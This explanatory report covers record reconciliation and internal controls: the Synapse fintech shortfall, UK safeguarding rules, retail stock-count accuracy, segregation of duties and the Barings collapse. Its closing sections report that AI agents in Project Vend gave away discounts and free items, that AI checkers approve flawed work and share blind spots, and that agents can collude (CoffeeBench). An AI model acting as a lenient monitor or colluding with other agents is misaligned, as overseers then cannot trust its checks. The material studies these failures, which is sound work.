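Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. A buyer was willing to take over the business if Synapse and Evolve settled their dispute and Evolve's accounts were fully funded, but the two companies could not agree. On 11 May Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed customers' balances, and Synapse stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve and Lineage froze the accounts, locking out more than 100,000 people.

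The arguments that followed show how little a ledger can prove by itself. NBC Chicago's *Nearly $109 million in deposits held for fintech Yotta's customers vanished* reports Evolve's claim that, on 11 April, Synapse's ledger showed $109 million of Yotta customers' money at a network of eight banks. About a month later it showed $1.4 million, although Evolve said that neither it nor the customers had received any funds in that time. Yotta's chief executive answered that another Synapse report, from 17 May, placed $112 million at Evolve, which Evolve denied having. A real transfer of that size should have left a matching entry in some bank's records, so the way to settle the question was to check the banks' records.

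Evolve and Lineage eventually did this. Evolve hired a consultant, Lineage hired a former Synapse employee, and both compared their own records with the Federal Reserve's and with information from the trustee. By December 2024 the banks had returned over $191 million of the $219 million they reported holding, according to another trustee report published by Cravath.

But the banks could only return what they had. Wang (2024) reported in June that they held roughly $180 million, while Synapse's records showed that customers were owed $265 million, so the first estimate of the shortfall was about $85 million. The trustee later estimated $65 million to $95 million, and the CFPB uses $60 million to $90 million. According to a July 2024 document from Cravath, the trustee reported no shortfall in the customers' demand deposit accounts, which held the money outside the pools.

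The estimates remain wide because nobody paid for a full investigation. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports that the trustee believed the shortfall existed before the bankruptcy, but had no budget to establish its cause or exact size. The known total is therefore a discrepancy between records, and some of it could be error in Synapse's ledger rather than missing money.

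Customers bore the cost either way. One Juno customer had deposited about $130,000 that she planned to use to buy a house, and Evolve told her in November 2024 that it held $1,182 in her name, according to Mint's *The bank behind the fintech revolution stumbles after customer funds go missing*. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the missing money because it pays out only when a bank fails, and no bank had failed.

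A court entered judgment against Synapse on 12 September 2025, with a penalty of $1. According to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* page, the penalty allowed the regulator to compensate customers from a fund that collects fines from other cases. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* page shows that the fund set aside $46,248,291 for them that November, roughly half to three-quarters of the estimated shortfall. The fund had paid out none of this money when Banking Dive reported on the case in May 2026.

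The same month, California's financial regulator fined Yotta $1 million for telling customers that their money was insured and they could not lose it. Yotta's Californian customers alone lost at least $28 million, according to American Banker's *California fines Yotta $1M for deceiving savers*. The regulator also ordered Yotta to send them their account statements for May 2024, two years late.

The courts have not decided who was responsible for the shortfall. A federal judge dismissed Yotta's case against Evolve in February 2026 because Synapse should also have been a defendant (Bloomberg Government, *Evolve Bank Dodges Yotta Suit Over Synapse-Linked Funds Misuse*, 2026). Yotta has appealed. Customers were still pursuing a proposed class action against an Arkansas bank in May 2026 (Konieczny, *Consumers Say Bank Can't Escape Fintech Collapse Suit*, 2026).

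### Daily reconciliation in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has made daily reconciliation part of its rules for payment and electronic-money firms. These firms are not banks but hold customers' money, which they must safeguard, generally by keeping it separate from their own. The FCA's policy statement on the final rules, *PS25/12*, says the changes "will reduce shortfalls in client funds" and return money to customers as quickly as possible if a firm fails. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes changes to the safeguarding regime* (2025) gives the rules' start date as 7 May 2026.

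Payments firms have to carry out two reconciliations. In the internal one, a firm uses its own records to compare the amount it should be safeguarding with the amount recorded as set aside. In the external one, it compares its records with those of the bank or other institution that holds the money. The internal reconciliation can find a mistake in the firm's calculations, but only the external one can show that the money is not in the bank. The Payments Association's *Navigating the FCA’s new safeguarding rules for payments firms* says that firms must do both at least once every "reconciliation day" to detect discrepancies early.

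Weekends, bank holidays and days when relevant foreign markets are closed do not count as reconciliation days. CMS's *FCA strengthens safeguarding regime for payments and e-money firms* adds that firms must reconcile money received for e-money separately from money for unrelated payment services. Separate checks prevent a surplus in one pool from hiding a shortage in the other. CMS also notes the FCA's reminder that reconciliation is meant to check accuracy, not just to keep records.

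Linklaters reports that the FCA softened some of its original proposals by simplifying the internal reconciliation and allowing firms to use a different method if they meet certain conditions, including approval from an independent auditor. Firms also need an outside audit of their safeguarding if they have had to safeguard more than £100,000 at any time in the previous 53 weeks.

Synapse and Evolve had known about the deficit for at least seven months before the bankruptcy, so daily comparison alone would not have saved Synapse's customers. A duty to tell the regulator might have protected them better. CMS says UK firms must inform the FCA without delay of the matters listed in the rules. This makes it harder for two companies to treat a large shortfall as a private dispute.

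The FCA intends these rules to be interim. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) explains that they support the existing legislation, and that a second stage would replace the legislation's safeguarding requirements with rules like the client asset rules that already apply to investment firms. Customers' money would then be held in a statutory trust, but the Payments Association says there is no timeline for the change.

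## Stock counts: comparing the record with the shelf

A bank keeps its own list of a customer's payments, but nobody keeps a second list of what is on a shelf, so somebody has to count the units.

### How often stock records are wrong

The best-known figures come from DeHoratius and Raman's *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), which examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one American retailer and found that 65 per cent were wrong. The average error was five units, or 35 per cent of the average quantity on the shelf. Kang and Gershwin's *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (2004) cites an earlier account of what appear to be the same records, in which only one in five records was out by six units or more.

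DeHoratius and Raman also found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4 per cent of the variance in the errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7 per cent. The other 71 per cent or so must lie between products of the same category in the same store, so a chain that audited only its worst stores would miss most of the errors.

Errors were larger for products that sold in large quantities, and in stores that carried a wide range or packed their stock densely. They were smaller for expensive products and for those that staff counted more often. Errors also varied with how goods reached the store. Together these factors accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation between stores and between categories, although this statistical link doesn't prove that any of them caused the errors.

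Kang and Gershwin found similar problems at a global retailer. In its average store, 51 per cent of the records were exactly right and 76 per cent were within five units. Even in the best store, no more than 75 per cent were exactly right.

Kang and Gershwin blame inaccurate stock records on mistakes in deliveries and at the till, misplaced products and wrong labels, as well as unrecorded losses such as theft. If a customer buys a cola and a lemonade at the same price, for example, a hurried cashier may scan the cola twice. The cola record is then one too low and the lemonade record one too high, but the total is right. Mistakes like these can make a record too high or too low, but unrecorded losses always make it too high. In one test, observers followed a manufacturer's best-selling product in dozens of the retailer's stores for eight weeks. The records were correct at the start, but by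 the end they overstated the stock by an average of 5 per cent of the quantity sold.

*Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same error rate in a British supermarket chain as the American study had found. Counts of about 24,000 products in 11 stores showed that 64.7 per cent of the records were wrong, with 39.4 per cent too high and 25.3 per cent too low. Errors tended to be larger for products that the store held in greater quantities, restocked more often or had to sell within days. Promoted products had slightly smaller errors, perhaps because staff check them more closely.

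Such error rates are common, but they vary widely between retailers. Rekik, Syntetos and Glock studied seven European retailers for ECR Retail Loss, an industry group. On average, about 60 per cent of the records were wrong, with individual retailers ranging from 6 to 73 per cent. The most accurate retailer sold fairly expensive fashion goods from stores with small back rooms, frequent deliveries and central camera monitoring. It contributed few products to the study, so its 6 per cent is less certain than the other figures.

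All these percentages count a record as wrong even if it is out by only one unit. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, found that retailers most often use such right-or-wrong measures, and that they don't agree on what an acceptable measure would be. A right-or-wrong measure gives the same score to a shop that has lost one can of each product and a shop that has lost fifty of each.

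### Phantom stock and frozen reordering

Phantom stock consists of units that the record shows and the shelf does not hold. The vending business has ten such cans. Suppose the owner doesn't notice, and customers go on buying:

| Further cans sold | Record | Shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 (a week later) | 10 | 0 |

The owner's software orders more cans when the record falls to 8. Only a sale lowers the record, and nobody can buy a can because the machine is empty. So the record will stay at 10, and the software won't order more cans, until someone looks inside the machine. Researchers call this inventory freezing.

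The reorder point of 8 was reasonable. As Kang and Gershwin explain, a business usually sets the reorder point at the sales it expects while waiting for a delivery, plus some safety stock in case demand is high or the supplier is late. If the machine sells four cans a day and deliveries take two days, the expected sales are eight cans, so the owner has kept no safety stock.

Safety stock would help for a while. With a reorder point of 15, the software would place an order when the record reached 15 and the machine held five cans. Customers would want about eight before the delivery came, so the owner would lose about three sales instead of all of them. But the record would still be ten cans too high after the delivery. If another six cans disappeared, the machine would be empty with the record still at 16, and reordering would freeze. In general, reordering freezes when the number of missing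 units is greater than the reorder point. If fewer units are missing, the order goes out late.

The missing cans cost the business $10. An empty machine loses $4 of profit a day, so by the third day the lost sales have cost more than the cans. Kang and Gershwin's models likewise show that revenue lost through empty shelves can far exceed the value of the missing stock.

Warehouses have some protection against freezing, in which the record shows stock that isn't there and so no replacement is ordered. Kull, Barratt and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Effects of Daily Inventory Record Inaccuracy in Multichannel Retailing*, point out that a warehouse worker who goes to collect an item and finds the bin empty will report it, so the business learns of the error without paying for an inspection. A customer who finds a vending machine empty usually walks away without telling the owner.

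Nobody is likely to report a stock record that is too low, even in a warehouse, because the worker still finds the item in the bin. The product stays on sale, but the owner orders too early and wastes money on excess stock, some of which may pass its sell-by date.

In weekly counts at one retailer, the ECR team found that 2,402 products, 8.8 per cent of those in the test, were out of stock for the whole experiment. The team treats these as frozen. But the first count had corrected all the records, and a correct record of zero would normally trigger an order, so some may have been products the retailer no longer wanted to order.

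### Full, cycle and triggered counts

In a full count, staff count everything in the store. Most businesses do this at least once a year for their financial accounts. The supermarket in the study by Rekik and colleagues hires an outside firm to do it up to four times a year. A team first tidies the store and returns misplaced goods to their shelves. Counting then starts in the back room, moves to the slow-selling areas shortly before closing, and finishes with the rest of the store after the customers have left.

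Counting after hours avoids the common mistake of comparing a count with a record from a different time. Suppose the vending owner counts 30 cans at noon, when the record shows 40, but compares that count with the evening's record, after the machine has sold five more. The record is then 35, so the owner finds a difference of five cans instead of ten.

A full count covers every product and finds both records that are too high and records that are too low, but it is expensive, and new errors start to appear the next day. At one retailer, the ECR team corrected the records and then repeated the count for several weeks without correcting them again. The number of records that were too high kept growing, while the number that were too low stayed fairly stable. The team suggests that stolen and spoiled goods do not come back, whereas misplaced goods often turn up again.

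A cycle count spreads the work out. Staff count part of the stock each day, and count valuable or fast-selling products more often than the rest. Retailers usually divide their products into three classes by annual sales. At the grocery and general retailers in the ECR study, the classes looked like this:

| Class | Share of products | Share of sales | Share of errors by value |
|---|---|---|---|
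| A (fast sellers) | 19% | 70% | 49% |
| B (medium) | 26% | 20% | 25% |
| C (slow sellers) | 55% | 10% | 26% |

A shop with 1,000 products might have 200 in class A, 250 in B and 550 in C. If staff count each A product every 20 working days, each B product every 50 and each C product every 110, they will count 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 products a day. To count all 1,000 every 20 working days, they would have to do 50 a day. Under the first schedule, they still count the A products, which account for half the errors by value, once a month.

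The weakness of this method is that frozen products don't sell. If the shop sorts its products by recent sales, a best-seller that has been out of stock for months will fall into class C, which staff count about twice a year. Sorting by expected sales, or by sales in the same period of an earlier year, would prevent this.

Managers also learn little from a single count about how quickly a record is going wrong. Kull and colleagues collected daily data from a retailer's distribution centre and found that the errors changed from day to day. They recommend that managers sometimes count the same products several days in a row to see how much the errors vary and get some indication of the cause.

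A triggered count starts when something looks odd, such as a popular product that has stopped selling. The vending machine normally sells four cans a day. If customers arrive independently of one another, the chance of no sales in t days at an average of λ sales a day is

P(no sales) = e^(−λt)

A product that averages four sales a day has about a 2 per cent chance of selling none in a day while in stock, so a single day without sales would justify a visit to the machine. For a product that averages one sale a week, the chance of a week without sales is 37 per cent, so such a week is only weak evidence that the product has run out. The chance doesn't fall to 5 per cent until three weeks have passed. Zero-sales triggers are therefore quick for popular products and slow for the rest. They also miss records that are too low and losses that haven't yet emptied the shelf.

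In a 2016 field experiment, which Rekik and colleagues summarise, Chuang, Oliva and Liu used runs of days without sales to predict which products were missing from the shelves. They sent auditors to check eight products affected by inventory freezing, and sales of those products improved. Eight products are too few to show how well the method would work across a whole store.

### Mistakes made while counting

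Counters can confuse two similar products or type the wrong number. If they then overwrite every record with the count, the records will be only as accurate as the count. If they miscount 2 per cent of 1,000 products, about 20 records will be wrong afterwards, however many were wrong before. That is an improvement if 650 were wrong, but it doubles the errors if only 10 were. Recounting the products that don't match their records, before anyone changes the records, would catch most of these mistakes.

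Attempts to correct stock records can introduce many errors. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study by Rinehart of a US government supply facility, where the procedures for correcting discrepancies had caused about 80 per cent of them. That study is old and covers only one facility, but more recent data also give cause for concern. At one retailer in the ECR study, the products whose records employees had adjusted most by hand also had the largest errors. Records tended to end up too low after employees removed units and too high after they added them.

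One explanation is that an employee sees an empty shelf, sets the record to zero and later finds a box in the back room. Employees may also adjust the most troublesome records most often, in which case the adjustments would partly result from errors rather than cause them. Either way, a glance at the shelf can miss stock, so an employee should look everywhere the product might be before setting its record to zero.

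Counters who can see the record may also be tempted to agree with it. If the vending owner's assistant knows the record shows 40 cans and counts 38 in a hurry, the assistant can easily assume that the count missed two. Because a count made with the record in view may not be independent evidence, many businesses use blind counts, in which the counter writes down a figure without seeing the record.

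*Inventory Record Inaccuracy: Optimal Inspection and Labor Effects* used more than 60,000 corrections from a global retailer and found that the amount of labour in a store and the mix of staff also had substantial effects on accuracy. Rekik and colleagues report related work from five stores in which full-time staff reduced errors and part-time staff did not. The studies they review found that radio tags, which let a scanner detect products without anyone handling them, reduce errors considerably but do not eliminate them.

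### Keeping a range of possibilities

An ordinary stock record contains one number, with no indication of how reliable it is. *Retail inventory management when records are inaccurate* (DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage, 2008) proposes replacing that number with a probability for each quantity that might be on the shelf. The software then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities from sales data, raising the probability of the quantities that best explain the data.

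Suppose the vending machine's record shows 10 cans. From past counts, the owner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the record is right, a 10 per cent chance that the machine holds five cans and a 10 per cent chance that it is empty. (A real system would consider every quantity.) The next day the machine sells nothing. The chance of this is about 2 per cent if the machine has cans, as calculated above, and 100 per cent if it is empty.

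| Cans in the machine | Probability before | Chance of no sales | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2% | 0.016 | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 2% | 0.002 | 2% |
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 0.100 | 85% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.118 | 100% (rounded) |

To get the last column, the software divides each product by their total, 0.118. One day without sales has raised the probability of an empty machine from 10 to 85 per cent. The average of the possible quantities, weighted by their probabilities, has fallen from 8.5 cans to 1.4. If the software compares this average with the reorder point of 8, it will now order more cans, whereas the ordinary record would have stayed at 10 and triggered no order.

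A sale also provides evidence. If the machine had sold two cans that day, it could not have been empty in the morning. The probability that the record was accurate would have risen to 89 per cent, and the software would have subtracted two cans from each remaining possible stock level. The software also has to allow for new losses every day, so without a count its estimate gradually becomes less certain.

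The method depends on a good estimate of demand. If the machine stands in an office that closes for a week, the software will estimate that it is empty unless someone enters the holiday. The owner will then receive cans that the business doesn't need. The method also doesn't stop the losses.

Software that estimates stock as probabilities can request a count when an estimate is uncertain. Chehrazi (2025), in *Exact Characterization of the Jointly Optimal Restocking and Auditing Policy*, derives the best policy for restocking and counting together when the business sees sales but not losses. Simpler methods may be nearly as good. A 2023 study by DeHoratius and others, which Rekik and colleagues also review, compared ways of choosing which products a store should count each morning. Some methods used a statistical model of the errors, and others sorted the products by an operational measure.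 On every measure of performance, at least one of the sorting rules did as well as the best model.

### Do counts increase sales?

If phantom stock keeps products off the shelves, correcting the records should increase sales. RGIS's *ECR Inventory Accuracy Research Study* puts the increase at 4 to 8 per cent, which could be worth €400 million to €800 million a year to a grocer with sales of €10 billion. RGIS carries out stock counts for retailers, so it has an interest in a high figure. RGIS's summary also gives 6.6 units as the average error for records that were too high, but the original report gives that figure for records that were too low.

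The 4 to 8 per cent comes from the ECR study, in which the seven retailers paired similar stores and counted the stock in one store of each pair, leaving the other as a control. The researchers had data on about a million product records from roughly 100 stores, but only 233,000 fitted the design. In the 12 weeks after the count, the counted stores sold an average of 6 per cent more than their controls, ranging from 3.8 to 8.4 per cent across retailers.

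The calculation used only sales after the count. If a counted store had always sold 4 per cent more than its control, the calculation would have shown a 4 per cent gain even if the count had no effect. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing stores with similar earlier sales, but they did not subtract any remaining difference. They write that the work "was not about establishing causality", and they left the significance tests out of the report.

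Only 6 per cent of the most accurate retailer's records were wrong, yet its stores where stock was counted sold at least 3.8 per cent more than the control stores. If the products with wrong records had average sales, correcting the records would have had to increase those products' sales by about 60 per cent to produce that gain. The researchers present the gain as good news for accurate retailers, but it is also a reason for caution, because the stores may not have been well matched.

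Other results fit the idea that the counts helped. The sales gain was more than 14 per cent for products with large errors, about 7 per cent for those with medium errors and 2 per cent for those with small ones. Sales of some products fell, but many of these were attractive to thieves, who took more once the shelves were full again.

Rekik and colleagues used a better method in their supermarket study, but only on one pair of stores. They compared the sales of 5,657 products in both stores for two months before and two months after a count in one of them. Average sales per product fell from £4.21 to £3.53 (about 16 per cent) in the control store, and from £3.96 to £3.67 (about 7 per cent) in the counted store. The difference between the two falls was about £0.40, or 11 per cent of average sales. The researchers call this difference an "11% store-wide sales lift" and attribute it to the count,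 although sales fell in both stores.

This method removes any constant difference between the stores. It can't remove the effect of an event that affects only one of them, such as roadworks outside the control store or a new competitor nearby. Comparing thousands of products doesn't help, because such an event would affect most of them at once. The stores also differed in that the counted store had no car park and took 68 per cent of its payments at self-service tills, while the control had free parking and took 36 per cent that way.

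The researchers then divided the products by type of error and found a gain only among those whose records had been too high, not those whose records had been right or too low, which is what freezing would produce. However, the statistical model identifies the overstated products only in the counted store and only after the count, so it does not allow for how well they sold before. Products with higher sales were somewhat more likely to have records that were too high, which could account for part of the apparent gain. The ECR study, by three of the same researchers, found gains for both kinds of error. It suggests that when a record was too low, the unrecorded units were often in the back room, where customers couldn't buy them and staff didn't look.

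The study also reports a much larger gain in pounds for fresh food than for other products, but fresh products sell more to begin with. Relative to expected sales, the study's figures imply a gain of about 13 per cent for fresh food and 11 per cent for the rest.

DeHoratius and Raman had estimated in a simulation that freezing costs a retailer about 1 per cent of its sales, and they thought the true loss was higher. So counting probably recovers some lost sales, but it's unclear from the evidence whether a typical shop should expect 1 per cent or 10. A retailer could find out by repeating the experiment with many pairs of stores, choosing at random which store in each pair to count, and comparing sales before and after. It would also need to record the cost of the counts, which Rekik and colleagues did not have.

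## Segregation of duties: why one person should not do it all

A stock count does not protect against an employee who steals cans and also does the counting. Businesses therefore use segregation of duties, which means that different people approve a transaction, record it, check it and keep the assets involved. If one of them steals or makes a mistake, somebody else has a chance to notice.

### One purchase, four duties

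Suppose the vending business has grown to four employees and orders another 100 cans at $1 each. A manager approves the order and the payment. A storekeeper receives and stores the cans. A bookkeeper enters the purchase in the ledger. A checker compares the ledger with the bank statement and counts the cans.

If the storekeeper takes ten cans, the checker's count will be ten below the stock record, which the storekeeper can't change. If the bookkeeper enters the $100 payment as $10, the checker will find a $90 difference from the bank statement. Giving one person any two of the duties opens a gap:

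| Combined duties | What becomes possible | Why the others may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and custody | The manager orders 100 cans, signs for 100 and takes 20 home | The order, delivery note and invoice all show 100. A count finds the gap later, but not when the cans went missing |
| Approval and recording | The manager approves $100 for repairs that never happened, pays it to a company the manager secretly owns, and enters it as an expense | The bank and the ledger both show $100, and a repair leaves nothing to count |
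| Approval and checking | The manager approves the same $100 invoice twice by mistake | The manager is also the person who reads the bank statement, and already believes that both payments are genuine |
| Custody and recording | The storekeeper takes ten cans and enters them as burst | The stock record falls to match the shelf, so a count finds no discrepancy |
| Custody and checking | The storekeeper takes ten cans and reports a full count | The reported count agrees with the record |
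| Recording and checking | The bookkeeper enters the $100 payment as $10 and hides the $90 difference with a forced entry | Nobody else compares the ledger with the bank |

The bookkeeper in the last row gains nothing from the forced entry, because they have no access to the cans or the money. But the entry could leave an error in the books or happen to hide somebody else's theft.

A storekeeper who can write off cans as burst is harder to catch than one who can only lie about a count. A surprise count would expose the lie, but it would not expose a false write-off, because the write-off has already lowered the recorded stock to match the shelf. The business therefore has to control write-offs, for example by having the manager inspect the burst cans before approving each one.

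Separation also helps when everyone is honest. If a storekeeper counts 90 cans and the bookkeeper's invoice shows 100, the mismatch prompts somebody to ring the supplier. One person doing both jobs might copy the 100 from the invoice without counting the cans.

Separate job titles don't guarantee that duties are separated. A bookkeeper who knows the manager's password can both approve a payment and record it.

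### Barings

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of trading losses that reached £827 million. The losses came from its Singapore subsidiary, where Nick Leeson had been general manager and head trader since 1992. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) presented the official findings that July. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised them for Parliament the day it was published (Hansard, 1995).

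Leeson also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades. *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings* explains that he could start a trade and then make sure staff settled and recorded it as he instructed. In the vending business, this would be like letting the manager who approves purchases also keep the ledger.

The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. Most of the rest came in the last two weeks of February 1995, when every market where Leeson had open positions moved against him, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

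Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act on this advice. Roughly three-quarters of the eventual loss came after the end of that year.

A separate back office might not have been enough, though. Leeson was general manager, so the new head of the back office could have ended up reporting to him. The money to cover the losses also came mainly from London, where nobody checked whether Singapore's requests were valid or tried to reconcile them with known trades. Managers there generally believed they were lending to clients, but they did not ask why the loans came to more than £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million as security.

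Staff in Barings' London office had power over the money and could have checked Leeson's work. They had some information about the account he used to hide the losses, but nobody analysed it. Throughout 1994, no manager at Barings accepted responsibility for what he was doing. The subsidiary's outside auditor had described its controls as satisfactory.

Leeson declined to co-operate with the inquiry, and his solicitors disputed its conclusions without giving details. The board also could not obtain some documents because of legal obstacles in Singapore, and it could not establish his motives or whether he had acted alone.

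### When two checkers share a blind spot

Even when a second person does check, the benefit depends on whether that person catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Out of 1,000 errors, 200 get past the first checker and 40 get past both.

Now suppose the second checker is bound to miss half of whatever the first one misses. Perhaps they learned the job from the same person, or both rely on the supplier's delivery note. Of the 200 errors that get past the first checker, the second will certainly miss 100. The second also has the usual 20 per cent chance of missing each of the other 100, which adds 20 more. In total 120 errors get past both, or 12 per cent:

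0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

The second checker now catches 80 errors instead of 160, so the shared blind spot has removed half the benefit. In general, if each checker misses a share m of the errors, and the second is bound to miss a share c of the first one's misses, then

share missed by both = m × (c + (1 − c) × m)

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second is bound to miss | Errors that get past both, out of 1,000 |
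|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 25% | 80 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 75% | 160 |
| 100% | 200 |

A third checker with the same blind spot would hardly help. The same 100 errors would still get through, along with about four others, so the three checkers together would miss 10.4 per cent of errors. Two independent checkers would miss fewer, so the vending business should ask its second checker to count the cans rather than hire a third to reread the delivery note.

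Checkers may also take less care when they know somebody else will look. If each one's miss rate rose from 20 to 45 per cent, two independent checkers would together miss about 20 per cent of errors (0.45 × 0.45), about the same as one careful checker working alone.

### Overrides and collusion

This arithmetic applies to honest mistakes, but a thief can choose what the checker sees, order the checker to ignore the theft, or offer the checker a share of the money.

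The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who defraud the organisation they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Investigators cited a lack of internal controls as the main weakness that contributed to the fraud in 33 per cent of cases, and a lack of management review in 18 per cent. In another 19 per cent, somebody overrode existing controls, such as when a manager tells the bookkeeper to pay an invoice that has no purchase order. Overrides were about equally common in frauds by employees, managers and owners.

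Almost half the cases involved more than one person:

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get round controls more easily. The figures fit that explanation, but large frauds may also need more people.

The accomplice was often outside the organisation. Suppliers made up 29 per cent of the answers about who else took part, and customers 11 per cent. Separating duties among the vending business's own staff would help little if the supplier delivered 90 cans, charged for 100 and shared the extra money with the storekeeper who signed for 100. The checker's count would be ten short, just as it would be after an ordinary theft.

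The survey can't show how common fraud is or how often segregation prevents it, because it leaves out frauds that nobody detected and those that a control prevented. ACFE asked each member to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, provided that the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The 49 per cent figure for collusion could be too low, because people who work together may be better at avoiding detection. It could also be too high, because asking for the largest case favours expensive frauds, which more often involve several people.

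### What separation costs, and what small firms do instead

Every extra person adds wages and delay. If a second employee earns $20 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each purchase, the check costs $5. That is 5 per cent of a $100 order of cans, but only 0.05 per cent of a $10,000 order. The machine may also run empty while an order waits for a manager who is on holiday. A business that makes $60 on sixty cans could not justify employing four people to handle each purchase.

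Small firms therefore rely on other controls, although many don't have those either. The table compares organisations of different sizes in ACFE's survey. The last column, taken from the accounting firm Porte Brown's summary, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, shows how much lower the median loss was in organisations that had the control.

| Control | Under 100 employees | 100 or more employees | Difference in median loss |
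|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 41% | 79% | 55% lower |
| Active monitoring of data | 17% | 58% | 53% lower |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% | 50% lower |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 8% | 32% | 49% lower |

These differences don't prove that the controls prevented losses. Organisations that carry out surprise audits probably differ from others in many ways. The audits may also uncover small thefts that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would lower the survey's median even if the large frauds were as large as ever.

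The controls could still work without a large staff. An employee who has stolen a $30 deposit can hide the theft by listing the money every month as still on its way to the bank, but has to be at work to do so. During a compulsory holiday, somebody else prepares the reconciliation and may ask where the $30 is.

A vending owner with only one assistant could let the assistant handle the cans and enter the transactions. The owner would approve orders and write-offs, receive the bank statements directly and count the cans now and then. This leaves custody and recording with the same person, but the assistant can no longer write off cans without the owner's agreement. An owner has little reason to steal from a business with no other investors. But nobody would be checking the owner's mistakes, so it may be worth paying an outside bookkeeper for a few hours a month.

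### Giving an AI agent a manager

Separating duties looks much cheaper with AI agents than with people, since a business can run a second copy of a model and pay only for the computing. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of this idea, in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money when it worked alone, partly because it gave customers discounts and free items too readily. In the second phase, the companies gave it newer models, better tools and a manager. The manager was a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests.

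The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved the request about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. The tighter limit on discounts seems to have shifted some of the leniency to refunds and credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite Cash's management.

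A high approval rate can be reasonable, since a shopkeeper might send its manager mostly sensible requests. Anthropic's explanation is that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model. For example, when an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

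Changing the procedure helped more than adding a manager. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Previously, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic date. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. The manager had judged requests using much the same knowledge as Claudius, whereas the research tools provided evidence from suppliers' websites.

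People also kept control of payments, so Claudius had to go through a human to buy anything. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, was more successful than the manager. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the clothing agent had a clearly separate job.

Anthropic did not test these changes one at a time. Over the same months, the models and instructions improved, and the staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for bargains. Anthropic's view that the forced checks were among the most useful changes therefore rests on close observation of the shop rather than a measured effect.

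### Models as lenient checkers

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study, gives firmer evidence that models approve too much. The researchers asked models that can read text and images to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The roughly 1,300 tasks included shopping on websites, using desktop software and controlling a robot. One task was to put the cheapest opaque phone case into a shopping basket. Scripts with access to the true state of the website or computer provided the correct verdicts.

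The models tended to approve flawed work, and sometimes wrote out reasons for the wrong verdict. In the worst cases they detected only half the failures. Giving them more computing time to reason or changing the instructions or scoring scale did not fix the problem.

*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026), a paper on keeping agents' stored knowledge up to date, cites this study as evidence that models are too lenient when they check themselves. The models also approved too much when the agent ran on a different model, so a business can't solve the problem merely by buying its checker from another company.

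Using the same kind of model may still make things worse. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' work against outside evidence, cites earlier findings that models mostly approve their own work when they check it, and that a model's errors overlap with those of a judge from the same family. Leniency raises the miss rate, m in the formula above, and shared errors raise the overlap, c. If two checkers each miss half of all errors, together they miss 25 per cent when they are independent. They miss 37.5 per cent when the second is bound to miss half of what the first misses and has an even chance of catching the rest. A single person who misses 20 per cent would do better than either pair.

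Andrade and colleagues found a partial remedy that resembles a blind stock count. They first showed each model only the task and the opening screen, and asked it to describe what a good result would look like. Then they showed it what the agent had done and asked for a verdict. This raised the share of failures the models detected by up to 25 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by up to 14 points, which suggests the models had not simply become stricter.

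### Circular trades in CoffeeBench

Agents can also collude. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) simulated a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by its own AI agent. The agents negotiated by message, set prices, delivered goods and sent invoices. Their only task in the main experiment, which covered 90 simulated days, was to maximise profit. None of the models tested as a roaster traded with the rival roaster or messaged it.

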